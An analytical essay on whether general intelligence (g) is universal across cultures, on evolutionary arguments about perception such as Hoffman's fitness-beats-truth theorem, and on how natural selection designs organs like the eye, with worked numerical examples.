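Sternberg explains the negative correlations by how children spend their time. Most families in the village expected their children to become farmers or do other work that made little use of schooling, and most children left school before graduating. Children who spent more time learning from their elders had less time for school, and vice versa. He also suggests that the general factor may reflect Western schooling more than the structure of the mind, because pupils who study many subjects develop many skills together, while an apprentice learns one craft well.

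His explanation of the negative correlations is plausible, but it also weakens the case against a general ability. Let *a* be a child's general ability to learn, and let *t* be the time the child spends on school instead of herbs, both measured from the average. Suppose that *a* and *t* are unrelated, that the child's school score is *a* + *t* and that the herbal score is *a* − *t*. Ability then helps equally with both, and the correlation between them is:

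(variance of *a* − variance of *t*) / (variance of *a* + variance of *t*)

If the variance of *t* is twice that of *a*, the correlation is −0.33. If schooling also helps half as much with the pattern puzzles, so that the puzzle score is *a* + ½*t*, the correlation between the puzzles and the herbal test is 0. Sternberg and his colleagues found this same pattern, and here it appears even though every score depends on general ability.

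The example assumes that schooling improves scores on abstract puzzles, which Sternberg himself thinks is likely. He notes that IQ scores rose by about 9 points per generation during the twentieth century, with larger gains in abstract reasoning than in vocabulary and general knowledge. Genes could not have changed that fast. The Kenyan results are therefore compatible with a general ability, but they are not evidence for one.

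Critics also object that knowing which plant to use is knowledge, not intelligence. Sternberg replies that vocabulary is knowledge too, and that every intelligence test measures some form of developing expertise. But psychologists include vocabulary because it correlates well with other mental tests. Herbal knowledge did not, so including it requires a different definition of intelligence. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, a later review that retells the Kenyan study, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment, and accepts that who ranks as more intelligent will then depend on where and when people live. An article by the IQ-testing company Riot IQ argues that every feature Sternberg ascribes to practical intelligence is really a feature of g. This argument is less convincing because the test of practical knowledge did not correlate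 with the puzzles.

The papers from Kenya also provide less independent evidence than they appear to, because two of them evidently studied the same group of children in one place. The study of Luo words had 86 participants and the study of herbal medicine had 85, and the psychologist Russell Warne pointed out the overlap in notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019).

### Looking for g outside the West

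Warne and his student Cassidy Burningham searched for the general factor in places where they thought it was least likely to appear if it was a product of Western culture. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), they used existing data from countries that the United Nations classed as among the poorer and where less than half the population was white or European. Each dataset had to include scores on at least four mental tasks, and they registered their plan before the analysis. They found 97 samples totaling 52,340 people, from two-year-olds to the elderly. The median sample had 170 people, and nearly two-thirds of the samples were entirely or mostly people under 18.

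For each sample, Warne and Burningham used factor analysis to see how many factors were needed to describe the scores. The number can depend on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors, so they applied two. If they found more than one factor, they analysed the correlations between those factors to see whether a single factor summarised them. A single factor appeared in the first analysis for 71 of the samples and in the second for another 23. The remaining three were ambiguous. On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance in scores, close to the figure for Western tests.

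This is good evidence that mental skills tend to go together in many societies. Warne also stresses that sceptics of g, including Sternberg, had collected some of the data. Sceptics would presumably be the most likely to include tasks that don't fit the pattern. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found the same pattern in Ecuador, where 217 adults took 11 tests and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive and large.

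The details are less impressive than the headline figure of 94 samples out of 97. Fradera (2018), describing an earlier version of the paper in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal*, says that the samples that needed more than one factor gave two. As with the dogs, a single factor above two others only restates the correlation between them, so the 71 samples that gave one factor immediately are better evidence than the other 23.

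The similarity to Western figures is also hard to interpret because the share of variance explained by the first factor depends on the number of tests. By the formula for principal components, four tests with an average correlation of 0.28 give a share of 46%, but 14 tests need an average correlation of about 0.42 to give the same share. The share also depends on which tests are used. The sample with the strongest factor, which explained 86.3% of the variance, had only four measures, three of them written verbal tests. Warne himself writes on Hypothesis that a very strong factor was almost inevitable in that sample.

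*An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) responds to claims about animals, but its objection also applies to comparisons between human cultures. Thomson's model of overlapping processes could explain a general factor in Zambia as well as in Britain. Fradera adds that finding one factor in every dataset doesn't prove it is the same factor each time, though he considers a shared factor the obvious explanation. To check, researchers would need to give the same people several different batteries, or give the same battery in many countries and compare the loadings.

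Warne (2025), in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?*, suggests that g dates back to early mammals and is a basic property of how brains work. If so, the comparatively small differences between human cultures would be unlikely to remove it. This argument goes beyond the human data and relies on the much weaker evidence from animals.

The 97 samples also don't fully rule out Sternberg's idea about schooling. A fair test would compare people who had been to school with people who hadn't, but many of the samples consisted of schoolchildren or used school-type tests. Warne's ambiguous cases include data from a 2017 paper by Gurven and colleagues on the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia who have had little schooling. Sternberg's idea would predict an ambiguous result in such a group, but a few ambiguous samples could be due to chance or to the choice of tests. Hints of g in mice would also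 be surprising if g depended entirely on a Western type of education.

These batteries also rarely included the skills that the Luo or Chewa would add to the list. Warne replies that psychologists in non-Western countries use Western-style tests and rarely see a need to add anything. That is weak evidence that the tests are complete, because many of these psychologists learned their profession from Western textbooks, and adapting an existing test is much cheaper than designing one. When researchers in Kenya did add a test of a skill that people there valued, scores on it didn't correlate positively with scores on the other tests.

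Warne mainly argues that cultural differences in beliefs about intelligence matter little, because what people believe about intelligence, in the West or elsewhere, is no guide to what it is. He says that people in many cultures have believed in elves and goblins, and nobody treats that as evidence that they exist. He thinks it is better to ask whether g exists, because the answer does not depend on how anyone defines "intelligence".

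The comparison with elves is a valid reply to someone who uses surveys of popular opinion to show that g does not exist. But it fails in one respect, because people's beliefs about cleverness can change their test scores. The Kpelle adults who thought only a fool would sort by category would have scored badly on a test that rewarded sorting that way. So even a psychologist who only wants to measure g needs to know what people consider an intelligent answer.

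### Why a shared factor does not make averages comparable

Suppose psychologists give a pattern puzzle to everyone in two towns, Northtown and Southtown, whose residents are equally able on average. In Northtown, a person's expected score is 20 + 5*a*, where *a* is how many standard deviations the person's ability is above the average (negative if below). People in Southtown have never seen a printed puzzle, and each loses six points while working out what the tester wants, so the expected score there is 14 + 5*a*.

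Subtracting six points from everyone's score in Southtown does not change how the scores there correlate with other tests. Factor analysis would find the same general factor in both towns, with the same loading for the puzzle. But Southtown's average would be six points lower, and anyone who ignored the difference in experience would conclude that its residents were 1.2 standard deviations less able, even though people in the two towns are equally able.

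A test has measurement invariance between two groups if people with the same ability have the same expected score regardless of group. Researchers usually check this in stages. They first check whether the tests form the same factors in both groups, then whether each test depends equally strongly on the factor (the 5 in the example), and then whether people of equal ability start from the same score (the 20 and the 14). They can use the averages to compare ability only if the last check succeeds. In the example, the two towns pass the first two checks but fail the last one.

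If Southtown did as well as Northtown on every other test, the puzzle would stand out and researchers could detect the problem. But if unfamiliarity lowered Southtown's scores on all the tests, in proportion to how strongly each one depended on ability, researchers could not distinguish its results from those of a less able town by analyzing the scores. Passing a statistical check for invariance is therefore necessary for a fair comparison, but it does not guarantee one.

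One solution is to change the materials. In Zambia, Zuilkowski and colleagues found that six-year-olds averaged 2.7 correct answers out of 10 when completing printed patterns of coloured shapes. A comparable group averaged 4.5 on patterns that had the same logic but were made from familiar objects. Earlier, Serpell had found that whether Zambian or English schoolchildren were better at copying shapes depended on the material. The English children did better with pencil and paper, the Zambian children did better with strips of wire, and they did equally well with clay.

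Another solution is to teach people the task before relying on their scores. Sternberg and colleagues gave reasoning tests to 358 schoolchildren in Tanzania, taught them relevant skills for five to ten minutes per test, and tested them again. Their scores before and after the lesson correlated at only about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 in a group of 100 who had no lesson, so a child's first score was a poor guide to the second. The scores after teaching also predicted performance on other mental tasks better than the first scores did, which suggests that the first scores partly reflected unfamiliarity with the test.

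Warne and Burningham agree, writing that their study reveals nothing about the relative ability of different societies and that nobody should use it for such comparisons. Their samples also took different tests, so even the first stage of an invariance check would be impossible for most pairs of samples. Warne adds that it is a mistake to give people a test from another culture without making sure they understand its words and tasks.

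### Does a history of misuse count against the concept?

Early intelligence testers made these comparisons, and many had political reasons to welcome the results. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes how people have used ideas about mental ability to justify power. Aristotle held that those who lack reason are slaves by nature and that men should rule women. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans more often appealed to God or inheritance to explain why some people ruled others. From the seventeenth century on, republicans appealed to superior intellect as an alternative to hereditary rule, and colonial powers used it to justify conquest.

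Nineteenth-century scientists measured skulls, hoping to rank races by mental ability, but by the middle of the century the evidence had discredited the method. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", then tried to show that mental ability was inherited and explained success in life. Cave notes that even in English, "intelligence" became a common word only around this time.

In France in 1905, Alfred Binet designed the first test that resembled a modern IQ test. He meant it to identify children who needed special education, but psychologists in the American eugenics movement turned it into a way to rank everyone. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford-Binet test in 1916, predicted that research would reveal enormous racial differences in intelligence. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank "Nordic" people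 above other Europeans and above Black Americans. His work contributed to racial segregation and to much stricter limits on immigration. Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

Cave takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound, and says that misuse does not discredit all mental testing. There is a good argument for the stronger claim that the history is irrelevant to whether the concept is accurate, because bad people can use true ideas. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and nobody rejects it because he was a eugenicist, including Sternberg, whose case against IQ tests in Kenya consists largely of correlations.

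Brigham's mistake also lay more in his comparisons than in the concept of intelligence. In 1930 he wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups. Warne and Burningham say something similar about their own data. Someone can accept all their findings about g and still reject all of Brigham's rankings.

The opposing argument is that this history is evidence about the researchers' reliability. When skull measurements failed to support the expected ranking, scientists looked for another measure instead of reconsidering the ranking. If people keep changing the method until they get the answer they want, getting it is weak evidence that it is true. This is a reason to distrust the early testers' claims about races and classes, and to demand better evidence from anyone who makes similar claims now.

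Values can also influence the content of a test. When Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet in 1937, they dropped some items that showed large differences between boys and girls, because they thought those items were probably unfair. They did not drop items for showing large differences between rich and poor or Black and white people. The decision about boys and girls was reasonable, but it means that the sexes had similar average scores partly because of how the test was designed. A similar choice could not easily have produced the positive correlations between tests, which appear in data from researchers with very different aims. So the history of misuse is a stronger reason to doubt differences between groups' averages than to doubt g.

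Correlations can't settle Cave's own point, which is that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates people. He also objects to claims that everything civilisation has to offer comes from intelligence, citing a 2014 article on AI by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists. He says people in the eighteenth century would have put industriousness and frugality first, and even Galton thought achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability. These examples show that intelligence is not the only cause of human achievement, but they don't show how large a part it played.

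The evaluation in a thick concept also explains why Warne and the Chewa can both be right. A Chewa parent who calls a responsible child more intelligent than a quick but unreliable one is saying which child deserves more praise, not whether responsibility correlates with vocabulary. A psychologist who finds g in every country will therefore not have shown that the parent is wrong.

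## How far evolved minds can know the world

A mental ability that people in every culture share could still be a poor means of understanding the world. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson argued that what the human intellect evolved to do limits how well it can understand the world. Finding g in every country would not count against his argument, since all humans might have the same limit.

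### Bergson's intellect and Uexküll's tick

Bergson thought that intellect evolved for making and using tools. To make an axe, a person has to treat stone as a solid thing that has fixed properties and can be cut up and rearranged. Bergson accepted that this habit of mind works very well on inert matter, and even held that physics gives us some knowledge of matter as it really is. But people also apply the habit to things that change continuously. He compared the intellect to a film camera, which takes a series of still pictures and imitates movement by showing them in quick succession, although none of the pictures contains any movement.

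According to Bergson, the intellect therefore misrepresents living things and duration, his term for time as a person lives through it, with the past carrying over into the present. His example was sugar dissolving in a glass of water. A physicist can express the time it takes as a number, but the number does not describe the experience of waiting to drink the water. Bergson believed that people could understand life from within only through intuition, by which he meant instinct that has become conscious of itself.

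Bergson's argument is weak where it moves from what the intellect evolved for to what it can do. Human hands evolved long before anyone built a piano, but people can play the piano well with them. Biology since 1907 also counts against him, because biochemists have used the methods he thought suited only dead matter to explain how cells copy their genes and extract energy from food. Bertrand Russell objected that mathematicians can describe continuous motion, because there are infinitely many more still pictures between any two of Bergson's. A defender could answer that none of this describes what waiting feels like. That may be true, but then Bergson's claim is about conscious experience instead of life in general.

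The biologist Jakob von Uexküll made a related claim about the senses. He used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular species perceives it, which includes only the features that matter to its way of life. His best-known example is the tick, which perceives almost nothing of the forest except the few cues it uses to find and feed on a mammal. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin, and then lets go. If it feels warmth, it has probably landed on an animal, and it uses touch to find a patch of bare skin.

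This claim is about what perception leaves out. A map of a city's underground railway leaves out nearly everything above ground but still shows the stations in the right order. The tick's three signals are also usually correct, since most things that smell of butyric acid are mammals. Such signals fail when something new in the environment produces them. Shermer (2015) describes a beetle whose females are large, shiny, brown and dimpled, like a type of discarded beer bottle. The males kept trying to mate with the bottles until they died.

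### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman believes that evolved perception is false as well as incomplete. He compares it to a computer desktop, where a blue icon helps people open a file that is not blue. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he calls space, time, physical objects and causality "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight". The main mathematical support for this view is a theorem that Hoffman and four co-authors published in 2021.

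*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, models a world that can be in any of several states, each with its own probability and fitness payoff. An organism cannot observe the state directly. It receives signals, and it knows how likely each state is to produce each signal. The paper's theorem compares two strategies for organisms with the same senses and knowledge. An organism using the "Truth" strategy works out the most likely state for each signal, then chooses the signal whose most likely state has the highest payoff. An organism using the "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff for each signal, weighting each state's payoff by its probability given that signal, then chooses the signal with the highest average.

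Their numerical example has three kinds of food and two signals, which we can call red and green.

| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Chance it looks red | Chance it looks green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A red item is most likely to be food B, and a green item is most likely to be food C. B has the higher payoff, so a Truth organism eats the red item. But a green item has a 1 in 5 chance of being the very nourishing food A, and a red item only 1 in 13. The average payoff is 5 for red and 6.6 for green, so a Fitness-only organism eats the green item and does better.

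The theorem concerns how often this happens. Let |X| be the number of different signals that the organism can receive. Over all possible payoffs and probabilities of states, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least:

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth when it does at least as well as Truth against either kind of opponent and better against at least one. In a very large population, it then drives Truth to extinction. The bound is 1/3 for four signals and 98% for 100. It is 0 for three signals and negative for two, so it is uninformative in those cases.

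*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular. That is fair for the claim that Fitness-only never has a lower expected payoff when both strategies have a free choice, because Fitness-only always chooses the signal with the highest expected payoff. The bound is not circular, since it depends on how often the two strategies prefer different signals. But to calculate it, Prakash and colleagues treat the strategies' preferences as unrelated, which is reasonable only if payoffs vary wildly between similar states. If a pool with slightly more water is usually about as good to drink from, the most likely state given a signal will tend to have a payoff near the signal's average, and the strategies should agree more often.

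The meaning of "truth" is a bigger problem. In the food example, the Fitness-only organism uses the probabilities of all three foods, while the Truth organism considers only the likeliest one. The winner therefore makes fuller use of accurate information about the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) raises this point by asking whether the theorem describes a case in which "fitness needs truth". Prakash and colleagues reply in effect that they gave both strategies this information only to compare them on equal terms, and that real perception does not estimate states of the world. They may be right about perception, but a contest between two organisms that both have an accurate model of the world cannot show it.

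### Too little water and too much

Hoffman and his colleagues also ran simulations in which the competitors have different senses. Suppose an animal drinks from pools whose water level ranges from 1 to 11. It dies of thirst if there is too little water and drowns if there is too much. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives example payoffs for the 11 levels of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0.

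Suppose two animals each have only two signals for the water level in a pool. The first perceives levels 1 to 6 as "low" and 7 to 11 as "high", which preserves the real order of the levels. The second perceives levels 4 to 8 as "good" and all others as "bad", so it cannot tell too little water from too much. If all levels are equally common and each animal can always choose between a pool of each kind, the first does best by choosing "low" pools, which have an average payoff of 11. The second chooses "good" pools and averages 17.6. Moving the boundary between "low" and "high" can raise the first animal's average slightly, to at most 12.5.

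With one more signal, the first animal catches up. If it perceives levels 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 8 as medium and 9 to 11 as high, it can choose medium pools and average 17.6 while still getting the order right. Accuracy and usefulness conflicted here because the animals had too few signals for both. In the preprint *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examined every way of grouping four states of a simple world. They point out that adding distinctions to those an animal already makes never lowers its best possible payoff if the additions require no extra resources, because the animal can ignore them. Real distinctions do require resources, so an animal may still do better without some of them.

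The rules can also handicap the accurate perceiver. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, rebuilt Hoffman's model with the example of an animal choosing among three bananas, which are most nutritious when yellow and much less so when green or black. The animal has four signals and must take the banana with the highest-ranked one. If the signals have to follow the order of ripeness, this rule makes the animal prefer black bananas to yellow ones, and it can score at most 0.479. An animal whose signals can follow any order can score 0.675. But an animal with only three signals, in order of ripeness, would score about 0.62 if it were free to prefer the middle one. Most of the gap between 0.479 and 0.675 therefore comes from the rule about which signal to prefer.

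### When an animal has more than one goal

Now suppose the animal also eats grubs, which live mostly near dry pools. There are 20 grubs at a pool with water level 1, two fewer at each higher level, and none at level 11. Good and bad pools both average 10 grubs, so the perceiver that did well at finding water learns nothing about where to eat. A perceiver that divides the levels into 1 to 3 and 4 to 11 averages 12.5 when it drinks and 18 when it eats, for a total of 30.5, compared with 27.6 for the first perceiver.

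The ordered perceiver has an advantage with grubs because their number falls steadily as the water rises. Berke and colleagues excluded such steady increases and decreases from their simulations, and still found that having many goals favoured accurate perception. They used 11 levels of a resource and two signals, red and green. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that assigned colours to levels at random. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices among 2 to 11 items. It always knew the current payoffs and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their colour assignments with occasional mutations.

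An agent's colours stayed fixed even when the payoffs changed from one choice to the next. For each number of possible tasks, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each. They counted an agent as accurate if every level it saw in one colour was lower than every level it saw in the other. The most common type of agent was accurate at the end of 8% of simulations with one task and 97% of simulations with 2,000 tasks.

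Accurate perception can win even when an animal has only a few goals. In other simulations with just two tasks, it won every time when the tasks had very different payoffs, 91% of the time when the payoffs were moderately different, and only about 10% of the time when they were nearly identical.

Martínez's own model, based on a decision that some bark beetles face, leads to a similar conclusion. The animal has two possible responses, and which is better depends on context that the sense organ has no information about. The sense organ can do no better than pass on what it detects and leave the decision to a later stage that can combine several sources. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for animals that act on a single cue.

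In the 2026 preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva offers a proof that covers both sides of the dispute.

For an animal whose perception stays the same whatever its current goal, the loss from giving two states the same signal depends on the squared difference in their payoffs, averaged over all the animal's tasks. Pools with levels 3 and 9 are equally good for drinking, so an animal that only drinks loses nothing by confusing them. Suppose the animal also eats grubs, and one pool has 16 while the other has 4. The squared difference is 144 for eating and 0 for drinking, which averages to 72 if the two tasks are equally common. An animal with enough signals should therefore tell these pools apart. Selection preserves the distinctions that the animal's goals require, and new goals can only add to them. This is close to Uexküll's view that a tick with few needs has a small world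 and an animal with many needs has a larger one.

Both results depend on the assumption that an animal's goals do not change what it perceives. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute this. If a pool looked different to an animal when it was hungry than when it was thirsty, the animal could have a different misleading perception for each goal. The standard of accuracy is also low, because an agent that sees 11 levels as only two colours gets very little information about them. All of these models also assume that the world really contains different amounts of a resource, so they cannot be used to test whether space and physical objects exist independently of us.

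### Does the argument undermine itself?

Hoffman and his supporters say that evolved minds probably do not perceive the world as it is. *Interfacing consciousness* says that when someone sees an apple, the probability that an apple is there, regardless of how anyone observes it, is "almost certainly zero". An obvious objection is that biologists discovered natural selection by looking at fossils, finches and other physical objects. If these objects are only icons in a perceptual interface, it is hard to see why anyone should believe that perception evolved by natural selection.

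One reply is that the argument relies on mathematics instead of perception. *Fusions of Consciousness* describes the idea that seeing the truth makes an organism fitter as "flatly contradicted by the mathematics of evolution itself". But the theorem would be valid even in a universe without life. To apply it to human eyes, we need evidence from observation that they evolved under conditions like those it describes. Evolution also produced the brains that do mathematics. Hoffman exempts logic and mathematics from his argument because organisms benefit from reasoning correctly about payoffs, but critics can say that organisms also benefit from seeing correctly how many apples are on a tree.

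A better reply is that the argument starts from its opponents' beliefs. The published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* states its conclusion conditionally: if perception tries to infer the state of the objective world, it does worse than a strategy that doesn't try. Assuming something to show that it leads to trouble is legitimate. But an argument of this form can show only that at least one of its assumptions is false, and that might be the assumption that an accurate perceiver considers only the most likely possibility. The argument also doesn't support Hoffman's alternative, because anyone who gives up the assumptions also gives up the evidence from evolution.

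A more modest claim is that evolution gives us reason to expect particular errors, especially where they are useful. A discussion at Leiter Reports (2019) mentions the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of an animal that perceives a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and is safer as a result. This claim does not undermine itself, because someone can discover such an error by relying on other perceptions. *Objects of consciousness*, a paper on Hoffman's side of the debate, concedes that perception provides genuine information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality.

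### How people learn what they cannot perceive

The animal that perceives pools only as good or bad could learn more if it could experiment. Suppose it adds four levels of water to a bad pool and looks again. If the pool was at level 1, 2 or 3, it now looks good. If it was at level 9 or above, it still looks bad. The animal has the same two signals, but it can now tell a puddle from a flood. What a creature can know therefore depends on what it can do and remember, as well as on its senses.

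Instruments similarly turn differences that people cannot perceive into ones they can. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to have different lengths. Berke and colleagues note that measuring the lines with a ruler shows the viewer that they are equal, although the illusion remains. People cannot see ultraviolet light as bees do, but they have learned from photographs that many flowers look quite different in it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that humans cannot see their own blind spots, but Edme Mariotte discovered the literal blind spot in the eye by experiment in the 1660s.

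People can use mathematics to work out what to look for. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell found that his equations for electricity and magnetism allowed waves that travel at the speed of light. The equations did not restrict these waves to visible wavelengths. About twenty years later, Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves with an electric spark and detected them with a second, much smaller spark. Humans cannot sense radio waves, and our ancestors had no use for them.

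Criticism from others matters because instruments and equations do not help much if people see what they expect to see. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of scientists reported seeing their effects. The American physicist Robert Wood, who did not share Blondlot's hopes, visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. Blondlot's team went on reporting the same results, and most physicists soon stopped believing in N-rays.

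These examples are strong evidence against the idea that people can know only what their senses evolved to detect, but they do not show that people can understand everything. The linguist Noam Chomsky has pointed out that rats cannot learn a maze that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction, however long they practise, and some truths may be as far beyond us as prime numbers are beyond rats. This is possible, and the lack of an example is not evidence against it, because nobody could be expected to give an example of a truth that no human can grasp. But rats cannot build instruments, write down their results or ask other rats to check them, so their failure is a poor guide to our own limits. Some limits also do not result from how humans evolved. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop,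 and this limit applies to any mind that works by following procedures.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

Critics of the intellect also point to practical skill. This involves a different limit, because people may understand something well enough to do it without being able to say everything they know.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. If a chess player could move intelligently only by first thinking of a suitable rule, the player would need another rule to choose that one intelligently, and so on forever. People do play chess intelligently, so at least some intelligent action does not require theorising first. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that know-how is knowledge of a fact, namely that a certain way of acting is a way to do the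 thing. They allowed that a person has to grasp this fact in a practical way, so even if they are right, a beginner may not be able to learn it from a book.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that science depends on skills similar to riding a bicycle. To stay upright at a given angle of tilt, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off. The sociologist Harry Collins later found support for Polanyi's view when he studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found none that had succeeded using only written instructions. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

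Such cases are evidence against equating intelligence with the ability to state a theory. People can even improve a technology without understanding why it works. But these cases do not show that any part of the world is beyond human understanding. Polanyi could write down the rule that cyclists unknowingly follow, even though he could not teach someone to ride that way.

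## How natural selection builds working designs without foresight

A cyclist's brain can apply the rule for steering even if the cyclist cannot state it, but natural selection produced the cyclist's eyes, muscles and sense of balance without using a brain. Critics who think people overrate intelligence often start from this fact, and they are right about it. How far it supports their view depends on how selection works, how fast it works and which designs it cannot produce.

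### Selection as an algorithm

An algorithm is a series of steps that can achieve something even if whatever carries them out does not understand why they work. Natural selection is an algorithm in this sense. Heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common, mutations add new variation among their descendants, and the cycle repeats.

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, traces the evidence to a test that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. They grew many small, separate cultures of the bacterium *E. coli* and then exposed each one to a virus that kills it. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. If resistance arose by chance while the bacteria were multiplying, a few cultures should have had huge numbers of survivors,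 because a cell that became resistant early would have passed its resistance on to many descendants. The numbers varied enormously, as expected if resistance arose by chance.

In special cases, the environment does cause a useful genetic change. Some bacteria copy pieces of a virus's DNA into their own and become immune to the virus. Lenski presumes that such systems evolved by ordinary selection.

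Natural selection differs from a single lucky draw because it keeps partial successes. Suppose a lock has 20 dials with ten digits each. Someone who tried one full combination per second would need more than a trillion years on average to open it. If each dial clicked at the correct digit, the same person could set the dials one at a time in about 110 tries, which would take less than two minutes.

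Natural selection has no target like the lock's correct combination. A variant only has to do better than its present rivals. But if the dials did not click, trying them one at a time would be no better than guessing, and selection would likewise do no better than chance if an organ were useless until every part was in place. So anyone who claims that selection produced a complex organ needs to show that a path of useful steps led to it.

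### What Dennett means by competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett summed up this kind of design as "competence without comprehension", which The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* calls one of his key slogans. Dennett (2009) begins *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* with a complaint that Robert MacKenzie made about Darwin in 1868. According to MacKenzie, Darwin's theory implied that something could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. He accused Darwin of putting "Absolute Ignorance" in place of "Absolute Wisdom". Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory accurately and was wrong only to find it absurd.

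Dennett compares Darwin with Alan Turing. In the early 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and it seemed obvious that the job required understanding arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do the job by following simple rules for reading and writing symbols.

Dennett applies the phrase to living things as well as to the process that produced them. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and gets more food as a result. The cuckoo does not need to know this, and nothing else needed to know it either, because the behavior spread through cuckoos that did it leaving more offspring.

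Dennett still thinks comprehension is real and useful. In his view, it comes in degrees and grows out of simpler competences. A biologist who understands why the cuckoo chick pushes out eggs can, unlike the chick, predict what it will do in a nest that no cuckoo has ever visited and plan an experiment to check.

### A path to the eye

The eye is the standard example of an organ that seems too complex to have evolved. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, worked out a possible path to an eye and calculated how long it would take. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. The cup deepens and its opening narrows, as in a pinhole camera. Finally, the clear material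 in the opening becomes denser in the middle until it focuses light like a lens. Each change lets the eye detect more spatial detail.

Nilsson and Pelger divided the path into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and counted 1,829 of them. Multiplied together, these come to a factor of about 80 million. They then estimated how much a trait would change in one generation:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

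The 0.5 means that half of the variation in the trait is heritable. The first 0.01 is the strength of selection, which they set very low. The animals that reproduce exceed the population's average by 1% of a standard deviation. The second 0.01 means that the standard deviation is 1% of the average. At 0.005% per generation, a change by a factor of 80 million takes about 364,000 generations, or 364,000 years for an animal that breeds once a year.

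*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model in which no virtual animals competed or had offspring, although people sometimes call it a simulation. Nilsson and Pelger assumed that sharper vision was always an advantage and that the variation needed for the next step was always available. An animal without the nerves to process a sharp image might gain nothing from one, so progress could stall for long periods. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* presents a tool for changing the model's assumptions. Its preliminary results support the original estimate, but the paper cautions that a model of the eye's geometry may leave out something important.

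However, the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too low. If change were 100 times slower, the eye would take about 36 million years, less than a tenth of the 540 million years since the Cambrian period began. Living animals also show that the intermediate stages are useful. Limpets see with simple cups, and the nautilus has a pinhole eye without a lens.

Each lineage also did not have to start from nothing. New organs can reuse old genes, so they take fewer steps to evolve. Zuckerkandl (2006) notes in *Intelligent design and biological complexity* that the same set of regulatory genes directs the development of very different eyes, and that octopus and mammal eyes use many similar genes.

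### How fast selection works

Most useful mutations disappear soon after they arise, because each one begins in a single individual that may be unlucky. Suppose that carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s times as many offspring as others, so that s = 0.01 means a 1% advantage. In a population of stable size, each carrier leaves 1 + s carriers on average, though the actual number varies. Let p be the probability that the mutation escapes extinction. It dies out, with probability 1 − p, only if the lines of all those new carriers die out too. If the number of new carriers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, then:

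1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s is small, the solution is approximately p = 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has only a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population. In a population of a million, it is still 20,000 times as likely to do so as a mutation that doesn't affect fitness.

The time it takes to spread follows from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. To go from one carrier in a population of N to one non-carrier, this ratio must grow by a factor of about N². The number of generations is roughly:

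(2 / s) × ln N

With s = 0.01 and N = 1 million, this gives about 2,760 generations. That would take humans 69,000 years at 25 years per generation, and bacteria a little over a year at 6.7 generations a day.

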